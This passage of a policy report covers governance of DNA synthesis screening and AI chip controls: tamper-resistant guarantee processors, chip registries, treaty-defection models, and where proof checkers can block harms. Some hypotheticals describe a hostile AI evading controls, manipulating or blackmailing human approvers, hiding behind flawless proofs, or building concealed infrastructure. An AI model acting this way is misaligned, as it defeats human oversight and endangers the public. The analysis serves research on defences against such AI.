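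Congress could require all suppliers to screen. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would have the Commerce Department write binding rules for suppliers, and the House has a narrower bill. Neither bill is law, and both expire when this Congress ends in January. NTI wants the next Congress to pass a combined version early in its term.

For now, most screening is voluntary. Five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) in 2009 to agree on a common method. It now has 36 members with about 80% of the world market, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*. The members include BGI and GenScript, two of the biggest Chinese suppliers. No country has to adopt ISO 20688-2, an international standard for screening.

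### Most of the DNA but few of the suppliers

The 80% figure is a share of sales, and the share of companies that screen appears to be much lower. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers, about 10%, have screening that outsiders can identify. Some of the others may screen without advertising it, so the true share is probably higher. Both figures can be right because a few big companies that screen make most of the DNA.

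For preventing misuse, the number of companies that screen matters more than their combined market share, because a person with bad intentions needs only one willing supplier, however small.

Suppliers that screen also make mistakes. Zakaria and colleagues cite a test in which a fictitious organisation placed orders that should have raised questions. Most of the suppliers filled them, including most of the IGSC members. Critics disputed the test's methods, but IFP reports that several unpublished tests support its general finding.

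### The price of being careful

Free software can compare an order with a database at very little cost. Checking the customer costs more. IFP cites a study in which a human reviewer cost $14.04 per customer and an AI-assisted check cost $1.18, with accuracy at least as good. A typical gene-length order costs $70 to $210. If a new customer places one $70 order, the human check costs the supplier 20% of the price and the AI-assisted check less than 2%. A competitor that skips the check can charge that much less, deliver sooner, and attract customers who don't want to answer questions.

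A supplier that screens its orders gets little in return, while everyone else benefits. No one is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a bioweapon, and after an attack it would be hard to trace the DNA to its maker without good records. Zakaria and colleagues call this a classic free-rider problem, and it has the same structure among companies as among states.

ChinaTalk replies that the biggest companies screen voluntarily, which they would not do if it were a serious handicap. This is good evidence that large companies can afford screening, but weaker evidence about small ones, which have less of a reputation to protect and fewer orders over which to spread the cost of a compliance officer. American DNA manufacturers evidently feel the competition, since their leaders joined the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in signing a June 2026 letter asking Congress to make screening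 compulsory (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)).

Mandatory screening looks more worthwhile for a government. IFP cites an estimate that it would save British society £3.50 for every £1 it cost, a net gain of £150 million a year. That works out to an annual benefit of about £210 million for a cost of about £60 million. If the estimate is right, Britain should require screening whatever other countries do, because its own benefit exceeds its cost. But the benefit depends on how likely an engineered pandemic is, and nobody has a firm estimate of that.

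### Purchasing conditions and border checks

A country that buys a lot of synthetic DNA can require foreign suppliers to screen orders without waiting for their governments to act. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that the United States buys 30–40% of the world's synthetic DNA. They argue that rules for access to the American market could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders worldwide, because foreign suppliers would have to screen too. IFP spoke to a German supplier that had already begun using a premium screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American research grants.

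The estimate of half fits a law covering every American buyer better than it fits the current policy, because drug companies make many of the purchases and may have no federal grant to lose. Screening is also easy to apply selectively, since a supplier can screen only its federally funded customers without building a second product. NTI notes that the policy does not forbid this.

Funding conditions can also lapse. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace the previous administration's framework within 90 days, and the replacement arrived 15 months late. ARI's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) warned that such reversals weaken the incentive to invest in screening and urged Congress to put the requirement into law.

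Import rules work better on machines than on DNA. A customs officer can ask whether a benchtop synthesizer has an approved lock. However, Atanda (2026) finds in *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* that American border agents have no standard procedure for identifying suspicious biological material, though they can seize it. Export rules already cover some machines. The United States and the Australia Group, 43 countries that coordinate such controls, list synthesizers designed to make DNA longer than 1,500 base pairs. In a 2024 report, IFP doubts that members enforce these controls consistently.

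### Free tools and neutral hosts

Baum and colleagues hope that making screening free will persuade governments to require it when they have held back for fear of handicapping their own companies. Their prototype could check ten billion base pairs a year at a running cost of about $8,000. They estimated that $50,000 of server hardware could screen the world's DNA synthesis output for five years.

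Free software removes one excuse for not screening, but a supplier still has to check its customers and turn some away. Zakaria and colleagues think that many suppliers in poorer countries don't screen because their governments have never considered the matter, and that few are actively opposed. Cheap tools and simple checklists should help. The researchers warn that demanding the most advanced methods from the start could drive these suppliers away.

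Who runs the tool also matters, because a Chinese supplier might hesitate to send its customers' orders through an American company. SecureDNA is based in Switzerland, took no government money, and labels each hazard by region so that its results follow local law. IBBIS, a biosecurity organisation that offers another free tool, is also in Switzerland, partly for the same reason.

### What Washington and Beijing could do separately

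ChinaTalk argues that DNA screening suits the United States and China because neither has to trust the other first. A country that screens its own suppliers is safer even if its rival does nothing, whereas a country that disarms under a treaty is weaker if its rival cheats. Each government could therefore pass its own rule and publish how many orders its suppliers screened, and the two could agree on a minimum list of hazards. China also has its own reasons to act, since its openly released AI models are hard to control once people download them, and its leaders don't want another pandemic to start there.

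This seems right but incomplete. Neither country has yet passed such a law, so mistrust can't be the only obstacle. Mistrust would be a bigger obstacle at the next stage, when the two countries would need to warn each other about suspicious customers. Mehta and Hopkins say that rivalry already discourages such warnings. ChinaTalk accepts that each country may at first have to deal with its flagged customers privately.

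### Whether partial screening is worth having

A pathogen made with DNA from a supplier in a country with lax screening rules could spread worldwide, and ChinaTalk concludes that one poorly regulated supplier can defeat the screening system for everyone.

IFP argues that screening can deter attackers even if some suppliers don't screen. It compares screening to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that helps police find stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in American cities where fewer than 2% of cars had one, because thieves couldn't tell which cars those were. Likewise, an attacker who doesn't know which suppliers screen risks a police investigation with every order.

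A simplified version of IFP's model shows what this argument needs. Suppose a share c of suppliers screen, each catches a bad order with probability e, and a buyer who is caught gives up or is arrested with probability q. Otherwise the buyer picks another supplier at random. The chance P of eventually succeeding satisfies

P = (1 − ce) + ce(1 − q)P, so P = (1 − ce) / (1 − ce(1 − q)).

The table uses e = 0.9, IFP's target, and q = 0.5, an illustrative value. It also assumes that nobody outside the listed places screens.

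| Who screens | Share of gene-length suppliers | Buyer's chance if choosing blindly | Buyer's chance if the gaps are known |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and EU | 36% | 81% | 100% |
| United States, EU and China | 69% | 55% | 100% |
| IFP's target | 80% | 44% | 100% |
| Everyone | 100% | 18% | 18% |

China's participation greatly changes the third column but not the fourth. If q were zero, meaning suppliers refused bad orders but nobody reported them, a persistent buyer would always succeed eventually. Reporting and record-keeping therefore matter as much as refusal. In IFP's fuller model, low coverage likewise brings little benefit, and the gains grow rapidly above 50–60%.

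The weak point is keeping secret which suppliers screen. IFP warns against publishing lists of those that do, because attackers could use the lists to work out which suppliers don't. But buyers can't follow the new American policy without such a list, and CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* confirms that the government will publish one. National laws are also public, so anyone can find out which countries don't require screening. IFP replies that some suppliers in those countries screen voluntarily, so an attacker still can't be sure of avoiding it. The truth probably lies between the last two columns, and nearer the third as long as the big Chinese companies keep screening.

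Partial screening also depends on long DNA remaining hard to make. Benchtop machines could change that by letting every laboratory that owns one make its own. In 2024 the best could print only about 120 base pairs at a time. At the time, forecasters whom IFP consulted expected a machine that could print 5,000 by about September 2028, but expected only about 54 such machines to be sold worldwide by 2030. If sales are that low, governments could require manufacturers to build in a lock before the machines become common. According to IFP, nobody was working full-time on securing them as of June 2026.

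## How proposed AI hardware agreements deal with states that stay out

Locking an AI chip against dangerous uses is harder than locking a benchtop synthesizer against dangerous DNA, because the same chip can forecast the weather or train a dangerous model, and governments haven't agreed on which uses to forbid. Some researchers therefore want to put a programmable lock on AI chips and let governments negotiate the rules later. They and others have also proposed ways to deal with countries that refuse to take part.

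### A guarantee processor beside the AI chip

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a device called a flexHEG. It adds a guarantee processor, a small general-purpose computer that sits between the AI chip and everything else and can read the data and instructions going in and out. A tamper-resistant enclosure surrounds both chips. If someone tries to open it, the device erases its secret keys. It could also blow microscopic fuses that permanently disable the AI chip.

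Governments could use the guarantee processor for verification or enforcement. For verification, it signs statements about what the chip has done, for example that training a model took less than a certain amount of computing. The statement need not reveal the exact amount or how the model works. The owner can still break the rule, but then can't produce a true statement of compliance, and other governments can respond. For enforcement, the processor blocks forbidden jobs. A proof-checking GPU would be a flexHEG used for enforcement, blocking any program that doesn't come with a valid proof.

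*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, by Onni Aarne and James Petrie, argues that rules built into chips probably could not recognise malicious use. A program that searches for security flaws helps both defenders and attackers, and the chip can't detect how people use the results. A chip would also have difficulty detecting that it was flying a drone, let alone whether the drone was dropping packages or bombs. Limits on things the chip can measure, such as the size of a training run, look more practical.

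The technology is still at an early stage. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) thought engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) knew of no significant progress on secure on-chip controls when they wrote *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, and they expected the controls to take another two to five years.

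### How rivals could trust one design

The United States and China would each suspect the other of hiding a backdoor in the device. Aarne and Petrie suggest three ways to build trust.

The cheapest option is an international review of an existing security chip. But companies design commercial chips under time pressure and for uses with lower stakes, and reviewers can miss a deliberate weakness. People have long suspected the US National Security Agency of weakening two American encryption standards.

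A wary government might insist on a joint design, in which engineers from each side justify every choice to the other. Aarne and Petrie think joint design matters most for the enclosure. Engineers can often verify a processor's logic mathematically, but physical defences are much harder to analyse that way.

If the two sides can't work together even on that, each bloc could build its own guarantee processor to the same specification. All data would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A backdoor in one would be of little use, because the other would block it. Aarne and Petrie suggest this might raise the cost of security from 5% to 10% of the AI chip's cost. Other countries could trust the device too, unless they thought the blocs were colluding. However, a hidden fault in either processor could act as a kill switch by making the outputs differ and locking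 every device.

A dishonest factory could also sabotage a sound design. Aarne and Petrie want inspectors from each major bloc at the plants, random assignment of chips to testing sites, and detailed examination of about one finished device in a thousand. If n devices are compromised and each has a probability p of selection, the chance of selecting at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With 1,000 compromised devices and a sampling rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance of finding at least one compromised device is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Examining three in every thousand would raise it to 95%. These figures assume that the examination always recognises a compromised device.

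Sampling is much better at catching large batches of compromised chips than small ones. At the original rate, inspectors would almost certainly catch a batch of 5,000 but would have only a 1% chance of catching a batch of ten. Sampling would therefore work better against a state trying to train a large model in secret, which would need thousands of compromised chips, than against a spy trying to steal a finished model, who might need only one.

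### Registries and the chips already in use

Inspectors also need to know where the chips are, so Aarne and Petrie propose registering flexHEG devices, other chips powerful enough for AI, data centres, chip plants and some chipmaking machines. Inspectors would visit a random selection of each. At a chip plant, for example, they would check that no production line was making unregistered AI chips.

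*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, by Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge, suggests starting a chip registry with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Later, each chip would have a recorded chain of custody, and if one disappeared, its last registered holder would be responsible. Scher and Thiergart also prefer to track chips from the factory, partly because hidden data centres may be hard to detect.

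Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, would require much more. Their draft treaty would give each party 120 days to register every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and move it into a declared facility. Parties would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction.

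Chips made before the agreement are harder to deal with. Aarne and Petrie propose a census based on chipmakers' records, then a recall to fit some of the old chips with guarantee processors. They would probably exempt gaming chips. They accept that a government could make its companies falsify their records, so the census would miss some chips.

Researchers disagree about how much it matters if a scheme leaves some chips uncovered. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that a scheme can work without covering every chip. If all new chips have the safeguard, the share without it shrinks as old chips wear out. The Montreal Protocol similarly tolerated a long transition. Scher and colleagues reply that the risk depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

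A cluster of 16 H100s would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, the most that the draft treaty would normally allow for training one model. One estimate is that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, after two years the same 16 chips could produce an equally capable model in about 80 days. An old stockpile could therefore become more dangerous over time, at least until the chips failed. The draft treaty tries to prevent this by banning research into better training methods, but researchers in states that haven't joined could continue it.

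### When breaking the agreement would pay

Aarne and Petrie also ask whether two rival blocs that had adopted flexHEGs would keep to the agreement. In their model, each side can comply or secretly cheat to get ahead in AI. Once the other side detects the cheating, it abandons the agreement too, and both race. The model uses these quantities:

- Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side.
- U(W) is the value of winning the race.
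- P(doom) is the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe for both, such as a great war or the loss of control over AI. A catastrophe is worth 0, and so is losing the race.
- P(W|D) is the chance that the side that defects first goes on to win, provided there is no catastrophe.

Defecting is worth U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) on average, so it does not pay if

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1.

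Aarne and Petrie's main example sets U(W) at 1.5 and P(doom) at 0.1. Since 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35, the agreement holds while the first defector's chance of winning is below 1/1.35, or 0.74. Other values change the answer considerably:

| Value of winning, U(W) | Chance of catastrophe, P(doom) | Agreement holds if the defector's chance of winning is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
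| 1.5 | 40% | Any chance |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |
| 3 | 10% | 37% |

Two evenly matched blocs would each have about a 50% chance in an open race. If winning is worth three times as much as the agreement, a bloc would therefore defect even without a head start. If it is worth 1.5 times as much, a chance of catastrophe above a third makes defection a bad bet however likely the defector is to win. (The paper gives this cut-off as 1/U(W), or 67%, but its inequality implies 1 − 1/U(W), or 33%.)

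The 10% figure for catastrophe is loosely based on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median answer was at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie raise the survey's figure to 10% because an uncontrolled race would probably be more dangerous than the future those researchers had in mind. But governments act on their own estimates, and a government that thinks the danger is exaggerated will find defection more attractive.

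The value of winning, U(W), is even less certain. Aarne and Petrie say that if states valued territory and resources in proportion to their size, U(W) would be between 2 and 10. At most of those values, the agreement would fail unless the risk of catastrophe were very high. They chose 1.5 because states may care more about keeping what they have than about gaining more.

Treating defeat as equal to catastrophe also makes the agreement look more stable than it is, since most governments would rather lose to a rival than see humanity destroyed. If defeat were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the limit in the main example would fall from 74% to 68%.

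The same calculation helps explain why a leading state might never join. If the state expects an 80% chance of winning and values victory at 1.5, it benefits from joining only if it estimates the risk of catastrophe at above about 17%. Its rival could offer concessions to make the agreement worth more to it.

Aarne and Petrie think verification would probably be more stable than enforcement between two such rivals. If one side stops complying with a verification agreement, the other can respond at once because its chips aren't locked. Under enforcement, a state that secretly unlocked its own chips could build a lead while its rival's were still locked. This counts against a proof-checking mandate, which relies on enforcement. Enforcement is clearly better against smuggling, though, because a diverted chip would still be unable to run forbidden jobs in a country inspectors can't reach.

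The model has only two players, so it leaves out small holdouts. A small country doesn't expect to win an AI race, but it may still stay out because unguarded chips are cheaper, foreign customers will pay to use them, or it can free-ride, as in Barrett's many-state model.

A third country can also weaken the agreement between the two large blocs. Suppose there is a 20% chance that it overtakes both while they hold back, and that racing would prevent this. Keeping the agreement is then worth 0.8 instead of 1, and the limit in the main example falls from 74% to 59% (0.8/1.35). Scher and colleagues thought that if the United States and China stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

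### What non-parties would lose and what joining would bring

Belfield models his proposed Secure Chips Agreement on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which restricts nuclear exports to countries without international safeguards. A new agency would set safety rules for advanced AI, and parties would not export large quantities of the latest AI chips to a country that failed to meet those rules. The country could regain access by complying.

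Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, makes a similar proposal in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), but would include China from the start. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, emphasizes incentives more.

| Proposal | Who would start it | What non-parties would lose | What joining would bring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure Chips Agreement | The US and allies in the chip supply chain | Large purchases of the latest AI chips | Access to those chips |
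| Aguirre | The US, China and other makers of advanced chips | High-end AI hardware | Technical help with managing AI |
| Scher and colleagues | The US and China | AI chips and chipmaking machines, and other advanced chips unless authorised | Monitored chips, and possibly security benefits |
| Gomes | Chipmakers and willing governments | Easier export terms for chips with safeguards | Subsidised chips and regional oversight |

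Denying chips works best against a country that can't make its own. Belfield's example is a "compute haven", a country that would attract AI companies with lax rules as a tax haven attracts money. It would need a steady supply of new chips, because old ones soon stop being competitive. He argues that the agreement needs active support from only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. His argument was more convincing in September 2024, when he made it, than it is now that China could supply a haven with Huawei's chips.

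Taiwan could follow the agreement without joining it, as it did with the Montreal Protocol. Scher and colleagues cite Taiwan's nuclear arrangements as a precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but it accepts international inspections under a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

Parties could also deny cloud access. The draft by Scher and colleagues would initially let non-parties rent chips in the parties' data centres, where inspectors could monitor the work. If that proved too generous, parties could ban the rentals and even stop non-parties from using AI models online. Starting with monitored rentals seems sensible, because Gomes warns that restrictions without a supervised alternative push users towards smugglers and lightly regulated providers.

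Most countries have little AI hardware to give up. Gomes cites a 2024 study that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered GPUs. Access to chips could be a real reason for other countries to join. Aarne and Petrie suggest that flexHEGs could also make it safer to share finished models. A developer could lock a model to particular devices in another country. That country could then use the model privately but could not copy it or remove its safeguards.

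Gomes argues that hardware safeguards are limited less by technical feasibility than by the difficulty of persuading companies such as Nvidia, TSMC, Intel and AMD to adopt them before any law requires it. He thinks chipmakers might prefer one international standard to many national ones, and might accept safeguards in return for permission to sell in more countries. Development banks could then subsidise pilot projects that use chips with these safeguards in public health, farming advice and education.

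The pilots are a good way to reach countries that stay out because of cost or lack of expertise, but they offer less to a rival power. Gomes suggests that safeguards built into chips would bind even hostile users, but this applies only if those users buy the chips. China has already questioned Nvidia over suspected backdoors and restricted purchases of the company's chips.

Scher and colleagues would rely on threats against states that stay out. Parties could begin with diplomacy, visa bans and economic sanctions, then use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt a dangerous project. They concede that India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons outside the NPT or after leaving it. They consider even one superintelligence comparable in danger to a mass nuclear exchange, so a treaty with the NPT's record would fail by their standard. Their threats might stop a small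 country with one large data centre, but a nuclear-armed state would have good reason to doubt that anyone would attack it.

### Sovereignty and abuse of control

A country that buys chips with built-in controls may give foreign governments power over its data centres. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that remote shutdown and location locks would concentrate this power in a few chip-producing states, chiefly the United States, and that importing states will resist. Nuclear inspections are an imperfect comparison because the IAEA works with states' consent and can't shut down a reactor remotely.

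One safeguard is to require several governments to agree before anyone can change the chips' rules or shut them down. Aarne and Petrie suggest that every major state or bloc would have to sign any rule change. For chips that need a regular licence to keep running, a licence from any one of those states could be enough, so a country's chips would shut down only if all of them refused. This would protect a country from a hostile government, but it would also let a country that broke the rules keep its chips running if one major state supported it.

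Scher and colleagues propose a treaty whose Executive Council would start with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto. Other governments might reasonably see this as two rivals agreeing to control everyone else's computing. Smaller countries might instead share a single vote, which is more than the treaty would give them at first.

Regular updates create another way to abuse the system. Petrie and colleagues suggest that each chip might need new firmware about every three months and stop working without it. One government could refuse to sign the next update and threaten to leave every country's chips locked. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a majority extend the life of the old version. They would also like chips to always allow small computing jobs and previously approved models, whatever governments later decided, though they admit that this would be very hard to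 implement in early versions.

Citizens might also fear their own governments. Aarne and Petrie would keep enforcement out of phones and personal computers, and note that if hardware is used only for verification, its owner can see and refuse each request. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse chip tracking and the monitoring of researchers, but argue that without a treaty, perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. That may justify accepting some risk of abuse, but it doesn't give a small country a reason to trust the United States and China with the controls.

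### The incentive to build an independent supply

Refusing to sell chips to states outside an agreement gives them a reason to make their own. Belfield agrees but argues that American export controls already create the same incentive, and that a fully independent supply chain is years or even decades away. Huawei's continued lag behind Nvidia supports his view, but a state that stays out may not need to catch up to be dangerous.

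Scher and colleagues worry that a country might join their proposed treaty, build up a chip industry with the other parties' equipment, and then leave. An AI chip is useful for a few years, but a factory can keep producing new ones for much longer, so the treaty would control chipmaking machines more strictly than chips. Parties could normally sell each other AI chips, but the United States and China would both have to approve each sale of chipmaking machines. The treaty's council could also limit the world's total chip production so that no party could stockpile chips before leaving.

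Aarne and Petrie suggest spreading the supply chain so that no state or bloc can make advanced chips alone. A party that left would then lose its supply of new chips, and its existing ones would stop working if they needed updates that the others refused to sign. China would have to give up much of the independence it has spent years building, which it is unlikely to do while the United States can still cut off its imports.

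## Which harms adopting states can block when uncertified hardware sits abroad

If China or another state with its own chip supply stays outside a mandate, adopting states still control the devices on their own territory. How much protection those devices give depends on the harm. To black out an American city, an AI in a foreign data centre has to send commands to controllers in America, which can reject commands that lack a proof. But a virus made in a foreign laboratory can spread without any further machine, so those devices can't stop it.

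Tegmark and Omohundro point out that an AI's calculations endanger people only when they lead to harmful actions. It therefore helps to sort harms by the location of the last necessary device, meaning the last machine an attack can't do without. If that device is in an adopting state and has a proof checker, the checker can block the attack no matter where the AI runs or who trained it. If every necessary device is abroad, certified hardware at home can't block the attack.

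| Harm | Last necessary device | Can a check at home stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign AI sends harmful commands to the power grid | Grid controllers at home, with the check | Yes, if the rule covers those commands |
| A foreign AI breaks into a hospital's network | Computers at home, without the check | Not until somebody upgrades them |
| Someone flies a drone across the border | The drone, from abroad | No |
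| Someone makes a pathogen abroad | A foreign synthesizer and laboratory | No |
| A foreign developer trains a dangerous model | GPUs abroad | No, although the model may later need devices at home |

### Commands to the power grid

Suppose a grid's controllers accept a command only with a proof that it won't overload any power line or cut power to any hospital. A foreign AI steals an engineer's password and orders twenty breakers to open. The password doesn't help, because the controllers check what the command would do, regardless of who sent it. No valid proof exists for this command, so the breakers stay closed.

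Such a rule would be hard to enforce. A single breaker has no information about whether nineteen others are about to open, so the checker needs data on the state of the whole network, and the sensors that supply this data need protection too. A check on one device is also enough only if every way of causing the harm involves that device. Attackers who could switch on several hundred thousand unguarded car chargers at once might overload the grid without sending its controllers any command.

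Even so, protecting critical infrastructure is the most favourable case for a mandate that only some states adopt. Tegmark and Omohundro want this infrastructure to run proven code on certified hardware. They mention that for 15 years the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of American nuclear missiles was eight zeros. A government can fix a weakness like that without any other government's agreement. Its own citizens also get most of the benefit, so it has little reason to free-ride.

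### Attacks on unguarded networks

Most office and hospital computers have no proof checker. A foreign AI that breaks into one may not be checked at any stage, even though the last device it needs is in the adopting state's territory. The state can require computers with proof checkers, but replacing the existing ones could take many years.

A 2024 online discussion between Omohundro and his critics gives a reason to put the check on the target computer. One programmer thought it realistic to prove that a piece of code resists certain attacks, such as those that write past the end of its allotted memory. Proving that a program will never harm another computer seemed hopeless to the programmer by comparison, because a series of ordinary requests might trigger an undiscovered bug in that computer's database. If this is right, checkers on foreign computers would have missed many attacks anyway,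 so the adopting state loses less by their absence.

Proofs at the target don't block every harm. Thousands of unguarded computers abroad can flood a website with traffic without getting it to run any code. An AI can persuade an employee by phone to make a payment, which the bank's computer then processes as a valid order. In *Regulating AGI* (2025), Omohundro warns that people who approve an AI's actions become targets for manipulation, bribery and blackmail. He suggests that social media and messaging companies demand a signed record of where AI content came from, but accepts that nobody can police the whole open internet.

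A proof can also rely on a false description of the hardware. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads certain memory cells over and over until nearby bits flip. Omohundro notes that common memory chips and Nvidia GPUs are vulnerable. A foreign program could come with a correct proof, pass the check and still corrupt the computer, because the proof assumes that stored data stays as it is. He proposes having AI write code that provably avoids the dangerous memory access patterns.

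### Drones, pathogens and foreign training runs

A drone launched from a neighbouring country can cross the border without encountering a checker. The adopting state can jam it or shoot it down, but neither depends on certified hardware. If cheap unguarded drones can fly 20 km, people living further than that from the border are at risk only from smuggled drones, which customs officers have a chance of finding. Unlike a drone that navigates by itself, one that its pilot steers over the local mobile network also depends on equipment in the adopting state, which could block the signal.

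An adopting state's ability to block a pathogen attack depends more on where the attackers make the pathogen than on where they design it. If a foreign AI designs a virus but the attackers have to print the DNA on a certified synthesizer in an adopting state, the synthesizer can block the job. They can avoid this check by ordering the DNA from a supplier in a country with no screening rule and assembling the virus domestically with ordinary laboratory equipment. If they do everything abroad, the adopting state may first learn of the attack when an infected traveller falls ill. It then has to rely on testing, quarantine and vaccines.

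Training a dangerous model abroad does not itself hurt anyone. What the model can do afterwards depends on which devices it can reach. If a state has protected its power grid but not its hospitals, the model can still be used against the hospitals. A very capable model is also more likely to find a route that the mandate's drafters overlooked, so adopting states have good reason to want to prevent the training as well. They can withhold chips and remote access from foreign developers, but this does little to stop a state that makes its own chips.

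### Trusted answers from untrusted countries

Omohundro makes a bolder claim for proofs in the same essay. He writes that they can provide "trusted results from untrusted AGIs running on untrusted hardware in untrusted countries". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can think about as well as a person.)

The principle of proof-carrying code extends to any answer that is easy to check. If a foreign computer returns 83 and 97 as the prime factors of 8,051, an engineer can multiply them and accept the answer no matter who controls the computer. Omohundro says the hardware that checks and uses the result still has to be secure.

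But checking the answer doesn't limit what else the foreign computer does. It could factorise the number and then plan a cyberattack. Omohundro describes certificates which show that a remote computer ran a particular program, or trained a model on a particular dataset, but they don't show that it did nothing else.

A proof is also only as good as its specification. A critic in the 2024 discussion thought it would be easy to follow today's bridge design rules and still build a bridge meant to collapse, because the rules work for engineers who want a good bridge. A hostile AI could do this and attach a flawless proof that its bridge followed the rules. Omohundro agreed that today's engineering practices probably won't withstand powerful adversaries. He wants designers to prove safety against every attack available to a specified class of adversary. Such a proof looks achievable for a small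 program, but an adopting state that needed a bridge would probably be wiser to design its own.

In the same discussion, Omohundro was much less encouraging about countries that stay out. A critic had pointed out that a hostile AI could act outside everyone's protected infrastructure by setting up its own in a hidden place, underground or off the planet, and using self-replicating machines to build whatever it needed. Omohundro called the problem potentially huge. He said he had designs for an end state that would guarantee peace and abundance, but that they "require that all AIs operate under a single proven infrastructure". He thought the period before that end state would be the most dangerous.

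His two statements are compatible because an adopting state can safely use a foreign AI's checked answers even while that AI remains free to cause harm. Only preventing the harm requires every country to take part. For hidden AIs, Omohundro suggested networks of sensors that provably transmit nothing unless they detect a specified situation. Rival states might accept such sensors under a treaty because the sensors would reveal no other secrets. He admitted that he didn't yet understand the dynamics very well. The sensors could help catch a treaty member that cheats, but a state that has refused the mandate can also refuse the sensors.

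Another critic argued that proofs about physical machines need intensive, continuous inspections to back them up. A proof alone can't show whether a particular machine is the one it describes. An adopting state may have neither a proof nor inspectors for a data centre in a non-adopting state.

### Searching for hidden GPUs

To stop dangerous training abroad, other states would at least have to know where the GPUs are. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the enforcement of an AI agreement into three sub-problems:

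- **Preventing escape:** stopping monitored chips from running forbidden jobs.
- **Preventing uncontrolled acquisition:** making sure that every new chip goes to a monitored facility.
- **Detecting hidden capacity:** finding existing chips outside those facilities.

A review of eight proposals found that they concentrated on preventing escape. The reviewers expect detection to fail first as dangerous models come to need less computing. Inspectors who control a building can always cut its power, and only a few factories make advanced AI chips, but a small hidden facility looks much like any other building.

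Koopmanschap and Barten's confidence about new chips depends on factories cooperating. The plan they consider sufficient would halt production at any plant that inspectors can't track, and an adopting state can't do that to a plant in China. They assess only technical feasibility, not disputes over sovereignty. If inspectors could track every new chip, they would need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began. If a non-adopting state made more chips each year, inspectors would have to keep searching.

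The search would start from incomplete records. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million (78%) to the companies that own them. Of the rest, it attributed about 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. That would be enough for a hundred clusters of 10,000, though many of the chips are probably used for ordinary work by unidentified owners.

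Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI had matched only 15% of the chips to particular facilities, partly because it looked only for large facilities. A chip registry would help locate chips in adopting states, but not those that a non-adopting state makes and keeps.

### Why small data centres are hard to see

States can use satellites to search for data centres without anyone's permission, mainly by looking for cooling equipment. A facility with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts (MW) and must shed nearly all of it as heat. It may occupy only 2,000 square metres, and cooling towers or large chillers look out of place on a building that size. Just 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower.

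A data centre a tenth of that size can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket. A cluster of 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect data centres above 10 MW but might miss smaller ones. In the test they rely on, an image classifier found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Four is a small sample, and they acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller facilities. But they could not rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if a government actively concealed them.

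Other methods need more help from the country under suspicion. Aircraft can take closer pictures if the government allows them to fly over. Electricity companies can look for customers whose demand stays high day and night, though they would also find cryptocurrency mines and some factories. Whistleblowers may be more useful against a non-adopting state, but a small site employs fewer people who could reveal it.

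A state that openly rejects the mandate may not bother to hide its data centres. Other states couldn't tell from satellite images what the GPUs inside are computing, and they would still have to decide what to do about the data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten leave that decision outside their analysis.

### What 10,000 hidden chips could train

The 10 MW limit matters because a cluster of that size can already do a lot. Suppose it has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and that training uses 40% of this capacity. The cluster performs

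10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁸ useful operations a second.

A training run of 10²⁶ operations would therefore take

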